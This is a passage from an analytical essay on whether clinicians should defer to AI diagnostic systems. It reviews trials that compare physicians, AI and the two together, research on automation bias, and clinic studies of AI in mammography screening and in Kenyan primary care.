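Professional identity therefore carries some moral weight, mostly for the patient's sake. It matters when the clinician's judgement is part of what the patient receives, as it was for Diane, and it would matter if clinicians who cared about their judgement worked more carefully. Clinicians also have a claim of their own, like any workers who lose rewarding work to a machine. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) discusses the common reply that people can find the goods of work elsewhere. This may not console a clinician who has trained for over a decade. But her claim is on employers and governments, who could retrain her or give her a part in redesigning the work. It could reasonably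 decide the matter in her favour when she and the software do equally well, but it can't justify giving a patient a worse diagnosis.

### "Cookbook medicine"

Doctors had a similar argument in the 1990s about evidence-based medicine, a movement to base treatment on systematic research. Eddy (2011) writes in *The Origins of Evidence-Based Medicine* that physicians used to recommend a treatment if they believed patients would benefit, but now they first ask what the evidence is.

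Critics called evidence-based medicine "cookbook medicine". *Evidence based medicine from a social science perspective* describes their fears that doctors who learned only to apply formulas would lose their skills, and that third parties would use guidelines, backed by money or law, to restrict what doctors could do. David Sackett, one of the movement's founders, denied in 1996 that this was the aim. PNHP's *Evidence-based medicine* quotes his definition of the practice as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. He also acknowledged the fear that purchasers and managers would hijack the movement to cut costs.

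The original idea was that each doctor would learn to appraise research for herself. Few had the time, so committees of experts did it for them and wrote guidelines. *The emergence of clinical practice guidelines* places these guidelines in a longer history of regulation. Regulation traditionally standardised doctors' credentials, but since the 1960s it has increasingly standardised their procedures too, so a licence no longer entitles a doctor simply to do what she thinks best.

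Some of the critics' fears came true, since insurers and governments now pay some doctors partly for meeting guideline targets. But doctors also changed their idea of a good doctor, and one who ignored strong evidence because she trusted her own experience would now seem unprofessional. The discomfort many doctors felt in the 1990s was poor evidence that following research was wrong for patients.

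The comparison with AI holds only in part. A guideline describes a type of patient and leaves the doctor to decide whether her own patient fits. It normally cites its evidence, and doctors usually help to write it, so much of the authority stays within the profession. Software produces a conclusion about the individual patient, often without reasons, and a company usually owns it. The complaint that guidelines ignore the individual therefore applies less to a program that uses hundreds of facts about the patient, but the fear of outside control applies more. Evidence-based medicine began as an aid to judgement and became a set of instructions for busy doctors, which suggests that software that only advises may also come to direct them.

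### The jobs that would remain

If clinicians defer to AI systems on much of diagnosis, they need to explain what their own role still is. Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians own the outcomes of decisions. Others see doctors becoming interpreters, advocates, stewards of AI systems or companions in illness. Each proposal depends on whether an AI system could do the job just as well, and whether anyone would employ large numbers of doctors to do it.

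Lantos expects doctors to become interpreters who can evaluate an AI's output, explain what it means for the patient's life, and disagree with it in front of the patient. In *Irreplaceable*, Lin (2026) imagines a man newly diagnosed with heart failure. AI recommends an effective but complicated combination of drugs, and his doctor introduces it one step at a time. Doctors also interpret what patients tell them. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, told Kolata that a "dizzy" patient may be about to faint or may feel the room spinning, and that a "dead" arm may be numb or weak. He thinks a chatbot can't get this information by itself. Emanuel and his co-authors disagree, because they count gathering information among the tasks at which AI already rivals physicians.

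Lantos's illness is evidence against his proposal. In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, he recalls learning that he had runs of a dangerous heart rhythm. Cardiologists offered him a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or medication without making clear which was right for him. ChatGPT gave him an optimistic and a pessimistic account of his prognosis, answered his questions, and helped him more than the doctors did. If his experience is typical, he concludes, AI will counsel patients and doctors will "insert the stents". Lantos, a physician who can recognise a bad answer, is not a typical patient, but software can clearly do some of the interpreting. Every diagnosis needs explaining, so there would be plenty of this work. Much of it wouldn't require a medical degree, although noticing errors in the output often would.

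Advocacy seems harder to automate. Lin argues that AI works within the rules of a health system and can't fight for a patient whom those rules fail. But in the future clinic he describes, the doctor deals with an insurance barrier by telling the AI to file a request for approval. The doctor's standing still helps, because an insurer may have to respond to a licensed physician and a colleague may do her a favour. Social workers and nurses can do much of the other advocacy work at lower cost, so advocacy could be a reason to keep human staff but not many doctors.

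A steward decides where to use AI systems, monitors their results and steps in when they fail. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists stewardship among five enduring responsibilities of physicians. Software can track error rates, but someone accountable has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Supervising every case is harder to defend. The BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. A steward might therefore do more good by auditing thousands of cases than by approving each one. But a department with 40 radiologists might then need only four auditors. If it kept the others to sign off results, they could become the supervisors Lantos warns of in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age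 of AI*, who are still responsible but have lost their autonomy.

Companionship would need far more people. Lin thinks that a patient whose cancer has returned needs another human to stay with her, because an AI has no concept of mortality. Chatbots do part of this better than many doctors expected. Topol cites a review of 15 studies, in 13 of which patients found chatbots' written messages more empathetic than clinicians'. Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence is not the end of the doctor*, blames the working conditions that have pulled doctors away from patients. American doctors spend 49% of their outpatient day on records and desk work and 27% directly with patients. The 15 studies compared text, however, and a patient may also value the company of someone who could have been elsewhere. Kao adds that a persuasive moment of empathy is very different from a lasting relationship.

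Whether doctors get time for this depends largely on money. In an eight-hour day, Giordano's percentages come to about 3.9 hours of desk work and 2.2 hours with patients. If AI halved the desk work, a doctor could spend almost twice as long with each patient or see almost twice as many. Topol wants doctors to demand longer visits together. Sparrow and Hatherley expect employers to choose more patients, because time per patient is easier to measure than care. They point out that American doctors failed to resist managed care in the 1990s and badly designed electronic records in the 2000s. Even a public health service might choose more patients, with good reason, since more people would get to see a doctor. A hospital that wanted to pay for companionship could hire nurses, who already provide a lot of it.

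Lin wants one physician to fill all these roles. That makes most sense when a patient benefits from a doctor who has both medical skill and personal knowledge of her. Such a doctor might notice, while talking to her about her fears, that her breathlessness is new. But doctors acquire that skill through practice, and software may take over the cases on which they used to learn. Giordano reports that in his group's study, language models matched or surpassed doctors in training at diagnosis under time pressure. Letting trainees decide for the sake of practice could therefore harm patients. Trainees could instead practise on stored cases with known answers, but hospitals would have to pay for hours in which they treated nobody.

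## Experiments comparing clinicians, machines and the two together

The claim that AI alone does better than physicians using AI rests on experiments. The most useful ones give the same cases to clinicians, a machine, and clinicians who can consult the machine, and score all three the same way. Many studies don't test the machine alone, which makes them less informative about deferring to it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can beat her own unaided score by copying a more accurate system every time, so it is unclear what she contributes.

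### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

The best-known trial is now partly out of date, because it tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians and randomly chose half to have access to GPT-4. All 50 could use their normal resources, such as Google. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which physicians had access to GPT-4.

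The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also put the cases to GPT-4 themselves, and its median score was 92%.

The 92% is the share of available points that GPT-4 earned, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Some points were for listing relevant findings, which a language model may do more thoroughly than a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case. The score comes from only three attempts at each of six cases. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points, so the true lead could be small or very large.

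It is also unclear why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that Goh and colleagues offered several explanations but tested none. Physicians may have prompted the chatbot poorly, stuck with their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions. Nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had previously used it at most once, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt. Hospitals could fix poor prompting with training or better software, but if physicians saw the right answer and rejected it, the case for taking the decision away from them is stronger.

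Later trials made the same three-way comparison. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do next for a patient. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* tabulates that trial's scores alongside those of McDuff and colleagues, who tested 20 physicians and a Google model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration.

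| | Measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Management score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among ten listed | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

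In every trial, clinicians scored higher with AI than without it, and AI alone scored highest. The gap between AI alone and clinicians using it ranged from less than one point to 16 points. The famous result, 92% for AI alone against 76% for clinicians using it, is the largest of these gaps.

### What the averages hide

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

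The second average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the machine alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine (g = −0.54). One research team used the same set-up for different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

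The *JAMA* essay relies on this reversal to claim that an AI that outperforms physicians also outperforms physicians who use it. The evidence is suggestive, but it can't establish a general rule for medicine because many of the participants were students or online workers, most of the systems predated modern language models, and results varied widely between experiments. In over 95% of the combinations, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. The analysis therefore provides considerable evidence about machines advising people, but very little about other ways of combining the two.

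Reviews limited to medicine have similar findings. Liu and colleagues' 2025 review covered 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party finished and handed over to the other. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 studies because AI tools improve clinicians' decisions only some of the time, often for no clear reason.

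The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI by itself, so a hospital can't learn from the other 91% whether the person was helping the machine.

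### Newer systems against doctors

Recent experiments often compare a machine with doctors but don't test the two together. The machine does better in these experiments, sometimes by a wide margin, but the doctors usually had to work without things they would have in practice.

Google trained a language model called AMIE to interview patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE with primary care physicians in text-chat consultations with actors playing patients. In the published version, which had 159 scenarios and 20 physicians, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 78% of cases and the physicians in 66%. Language models always work by text, but the physicians weren't used to it, and they couldn't examine patients or hear how breathless they sounded. The paper warns that the study doesn't represent usual practice. In a 2026 study of 100 scenarios that each spanned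 several visits, listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a Google system's plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases and physicians' plans in 72%. This is some evidence against Parsons and Rodman's view that management will stay with clinicians, though the physicians again had to type.

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and test next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compared it with physicians on 56 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both started with a short description of the patient and had to request every further finding from a "gatekeeper" program, which made up plausible results for tests that the published case didn't mention. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while the physicians averaged 20%. The physicians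 could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. A generalist who met such a patient at work would look things up or refer her to a specialist, so the 20% reflects what generalists can recall more than how they practise. The journal also chooses unusual cases, and a system that does well on them might order too many tests for people with ordinary headaches.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, April 2026) reports the most realistic comparison, using patients selected at random from those admitted through a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians read the same text from each patient's record, as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. They each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored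 the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually couldn't guess.

Epocrates reports that at triage, o1's diagnosis was correct or very close in 67.1% of the 76 cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The lead shrank as more information became available. In the earlier version, with 79 cases, o1 was 11 percentage points ahead of the better physician at triage and 4 points ahead on admission.

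Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". This answers the objection that AI succeeds only on tidy cases. But the two physicians never met the patients, so they couldn't ask questions or notice that someone looked ill. The model also depended on clinicians more than "AI alone" suggests. It was given a nurse's notes at triage, and later the treating doctors' examination findings and reasoning about the case. A hospital without those clinicians would lose much of this information.

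A system described by Ferber and colleagues in 2026 worked through simulated emergency records, choosing what to look up and which tests to request. It was right in 87.8% of cases, against 78.1% for ten physicians on a shared set of 311. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from hospital discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a stay, when they know what was wrong, so the simulated patients may have given unusually relevant answers.

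OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and current models would probably score higher. That makes it more likely that AI is better than a doctor at diagnosing a disease from a written record. But higher scores wouldn't show how AI compares with doctors who can examine the patient, because the doctors in these studies could not.

### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers have deliberately given clinicians bad advice. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing an ordinary AI model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Seeing the biased models' predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%.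 According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was 63.9% when clinicians also saw an explanation of the biased prediction, but this improvement could have been due to chance.

The harm from biased predictions was about four times the benefit from ordinary ones. If all diagnostic errors are equally bad and these figures hold elsewhere, using the AI would do net harm once about a fifth of its predictions were as misleading as the biased ones. That rate would be high for a tested product, but perhaps not for one that a hospital uses on patients unlike those in its training data.

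In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given errors had an average reasoning score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

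The physicians did not accept all of the wrong advice. Those given advice without errors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given advice with planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, they must have been right in about 62% of the altered ones, where accepting every wrong recommendation would have given a score of zero.

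Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

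### Bias, or just bad information?

A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a system with a better record than hers has made a mistake, but she has not necessarily shown automation bias, as researchers often describe these results. Wrong information from a trusted source would mislead almost anyone. Showing bias would require evidence that she trusted the output more than its record justified, or skipped checks she should have made.

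The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't settle this. It had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap of nearly 12 points combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The physicians also had no reason to expect that half the recommendations might be wrong, since ChatGPT normally does much better. Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, and their clinicians fell below it when given wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals with the same result. These studies show that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are with no advice, which matters for patients whatever the cause, but they don't show that the clinicians trusted the machine more than they should have.

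One way to study the influence of AI advice is to compare it with similar advice from people. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs. Some saw what other doctors had prescribed, and some saw an AI's suggestion. The AI's suggestions shifted their choices by a statistically significant amount and the other doctors' prescriptions did not, but that difference in significance doesn't prove that the AI had more influence. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by researchers who found that physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice, notes that nobody regulates the advice doctors give one another.

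There is also evidence that experienced clinicians can resist bad advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which persuasive explanations of wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by about 21%, but not among physicians. Medical students deferred to the wrong answers more than physicians did. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* likewise reports that incorrect assistance didn't mislead clinicians, and that they did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. These findings are hard to reconcile with the mammography results. Perhaps physicians resist errors when they can easily check the answer themselves, which they can't do with a subtle mammogram.

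How a hospital should respond depends on why clinicians accept wrong advice from a machine. If they are failing to check it, the hospital could require them to record their own view first. If they are trusting the system sensibly but don't know when it is unreliable, they need a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians, who received ChatGPT advice containing errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, so much of the problem may be that doctors can't tell which answers to doubt. However, because the signals came from other models, the physicians were still partly deferring to machines.

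### Why a pair can do worse than its better half

The earlier example of 1,000 patients showed that a clinician who overrides a machine can introduce more errors than she corrects. How selective she must be depends on how accurate the machine is. Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The accuracy of the pair is then

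a + (1 − a)c − af.

If a machine is right with probability a, and a clinician overturns its wrong answers with probability c and its right answers with probability f, the pair beats the machine only if (1 − a)c > af, or c/f > a/(1 − a). This threshold rises with the machine's accuracy. When the machine is right 73% of the time, she must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 11.5 at 92% accuracy and 99 at 99%.

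In the bird experiment, accuracy rose from 73% for the machine alone to 90% for the pair, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the machine's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so people must have replaced at least 5% of the machine's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

Over-trust and algorithm aversion do different kinds of damage. A clinician who accepts every answer has a c and an f of zero, so the pair does exactly as well as the machine alone. This wastes her knowledge, and it harms patients if she would have done better alone, as Jabbour's clinicians would have done without the biased models. The pair can do worse than the machine only if she changes correct answers to wrong ones, which algorithm aversion makes more likely.

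Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this happens. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

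Agarwal and colleagues call the radiologists' habit of underweighting the AI's predictions "automation neglect". This term is safer than "algorithm aversion", which implies that the radiologists knew the AI was better. If neglect had been their only error, they would still have done better with the AI than without it. The harm came from treating its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

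To see why, suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia and that a particular kind of shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it (invented figures). The odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 before the radiologist looks at the scan and 4 to 9 once she sees the shadow, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the scan because of the same shadow, so the flag adds no new information. If she treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and thinks the probability is 64%. She may then report a pneumonia that she would rightly have dismissed on her own.

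These are averages over many radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI helps some radiologists and hinders others, in ways that researchers don't yet fully understand. A department therefore can't assume that a rule for using AI that suits its radiologists on average will suit each of them.

### Dividing the work differently

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine AI predictions with their own assessments properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If the AI put the probability of disease near zero, its answer would stand. If the probability was intermediate, a radiologist would read the scan together with the patient's history. Radiologists would give up one class of cases but still use their own judgement in the rest. This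 works only if the AI gives intermediate probabilities in the cases it would otherwise get wrong. If it gave near-zero probabilities to patients who had a particular type of disease, no radiologist would read their scans.

Dividing a task between person and machine also looks promising. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work this way performed better, compared both with people alone and with the better of person or machine alone. The experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have been the cause.

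*From Tool to Teammate* kept clinician and machine on the same task but changed how they exchanged opinions. Each assessed the case separately, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians using this system scored about 7 to 10 points higher than those using conventional resources, whereas access to an ordinary chatbot had added only 2 points in Goh's trial. The AI alone still scored highest, at 90%, but its lead over the clinicians using the system was small enough to be due to chance. The new design therefore closed much of the gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone, but the results did not show that clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

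Pairing a clinician with a machine should help most when the two make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups combining people and AI systems did best because each often got right what the other missed. Physicians can also improve a machine's diagnoses, as they did for complex cases in a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues reported in *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*. Where the law or a patient's wishes require a person to decide, the pair should be compared with that person working alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They also raised fewer false alarms with AI, though the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically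 significant.

Working with an AI in real time may be harder. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions during a spoken consultation, while the physician was still asking questions, and found signs that physicians relied on it too much. An early suggestion can affect which questions the doctor asks next, and so what she learns about the patient. Experiments in which everyone reads the same finished case can't detect this effect.

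### What written cases leave out

Experiments that use written cases can show whether clinicians or machines reason better from given facts, but they don't test who would have found those facts, because the writer of the case has already decided which ones matter. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information. In Meehl's terms, written cases give the clinician and the formula the same data, which leaves out the "broken legs", unusual facts that should override the formula's prediction and that only someone in the room would notice.

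The scores also measure only part of what patients need. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur said that a model might get the diagnosis right and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. NOHARM, a test based on 100 real requests for specialist advice, measures this kind of danger. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the 31 language models tested made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and that their scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted how safe they were. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

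Experiments on bad advice also plant far more errors than a good system would make. Doctors who see three wrong answers in six cases may grow suspicious, while those who have seen 500 correct answers in a row may stop checking, a risk that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls vigilance decrement. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would miss a rare error and overestimate how many patients would encounter one.

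When an actor plays the patient, no one has to carry out the treatment plan. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE later interviewed real patients before their appointments, and the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

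## Trials and observations in working clinics

Breast screening provides the best evidence so far of what happens to patients when clinicians leave part of their work to software. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of radiologists. In 2021 and 2022, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which software selected the scans that a second radiologist would read.

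### When the second radiologist stands down

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*:

1. The software gives each scan a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist reads the scans that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. She reads the images first without help and then, if the score is 8 or more, with any marks the software has placed on suspicious areas.
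4. She clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or takes the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. The 1% of women with the highest scores should be recalled unless the software has obviously raised a false alarm.

At least one radiologist therefore read every scan. The software determined how many radiologists would read each one, and about 92% of scans had a single reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, in the two years after a clear scan.

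| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. There were 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed that the new procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure, as they had set out to do.

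The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% should be interpreted with care. The rates in the table imply about 82 cancers between screenings in the software group and 93 in the standard group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that some women in the standard group had cancers that were still undetected two years later. Finding those cancers early helps a woman if they would have grown, but if they would never have troubled her, she has been treated unnecessarily. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the lowest grade of cancer confined to the milk ducts did not increase, so earlier detection probably accounts for much of the difference. The trial hasn't shown whether using the software reduces deaths.

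Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Knowing a scan's risk should make a radiologist less likely to raise a false alarm on a low-risk scan and more likely to look hard at a high-risk one. This influence probably helped because the scores were informative, although researchers who study automation bias usually treat such influence as a danger.

The radiologists also overrode the software often. It gave 655 women's scans its highest warning, but they recalled only 38.9% of those women, despite instructions to recall nearly all of them. If they had recalled the other 400, and nearly all of those women were healthy, false alarms would have risen by about half, from 772 to nearly 1,170. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists must keep the final decision. This is reasonable if very few of the 400 had cancer, but the number of recalls alone can't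 establish that.

The trial is good evidence that the second radiologist is usually unnecessary. It can't show whether the first is too, because no group had its scans read by software alone. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women went further by letting software pass low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. According to the trial's summary, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, researchers also applied standard double reading to the same scans, and the software strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

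According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two strategies together found 252 cancers. The software strategy alone found 54 of these, and standard reading alone found 24. Of the 24, the software had rated 11 as low-risk, so no radiologist would have seen them under that strategy. Radiologists read the other 13 under the software strategy but missed them. The 11 women were diagnosed because standard reading ran alongside. A screening programme that adopted the software strategy would not have this safeguard. It would have to explain to women like them why no radiologist had read their images, and its best answer, as with a missed bleed, would be its overall record.

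Both trials concern a narrow question, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually provide a fairly clear answer. Jessie Gommers, quoted in AJMC, hopes the saved time will let radiologists do other clinical work and shorten patients' waits. Whether that happens depends on how hospitals use the time.

### Better records, similar results for patients

A trial in Kenya tested software that advises on almost any problem a patient might bring to a clinic. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes as she types them and warns her if something looks wrong. She decides whether to act on the warning. Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool, told Michigan Public (2026) about a sick child she would otherwise have sent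 home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, the tool studied in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and rated the notes of officers with the tool as better. Those officers had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

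Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit or none.

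Ranji uses this result to support his objection to the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI. Health researchers often follow Avedis Donabedian in judging care by its structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that are easy to measure. Ranji says that some of these are closely linked to better outcomes, while others spread on weak evidence. He points out that in Kenya the process improved but the outcome did not.

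Ranji's general point is sound, but the Kenyan trial supports it less than it first appears to. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, so even perfect advice could have prevented failure in only about 2%. One child like Njeri's would hardly change the average. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its care regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than at other clinics.

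Clinical officers also rejected much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. An officer may sometimes have known something she hadn't typed in, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the other 716. Because officers were free to ignore the advice and often did, the trial doesn't show whether patients would have fared better or worse if officers had deferred more.

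Topol is more hopeful about AI in Nairobi, citing an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in which AI Consult reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The two studies are compatible because an error may do the patient no harm within a fortnight, and some errors, such as missing high blood pressure, take years to do harm. In the later trial, however, officers with AI were no more likely than those without it to diagnose high blood pressure.

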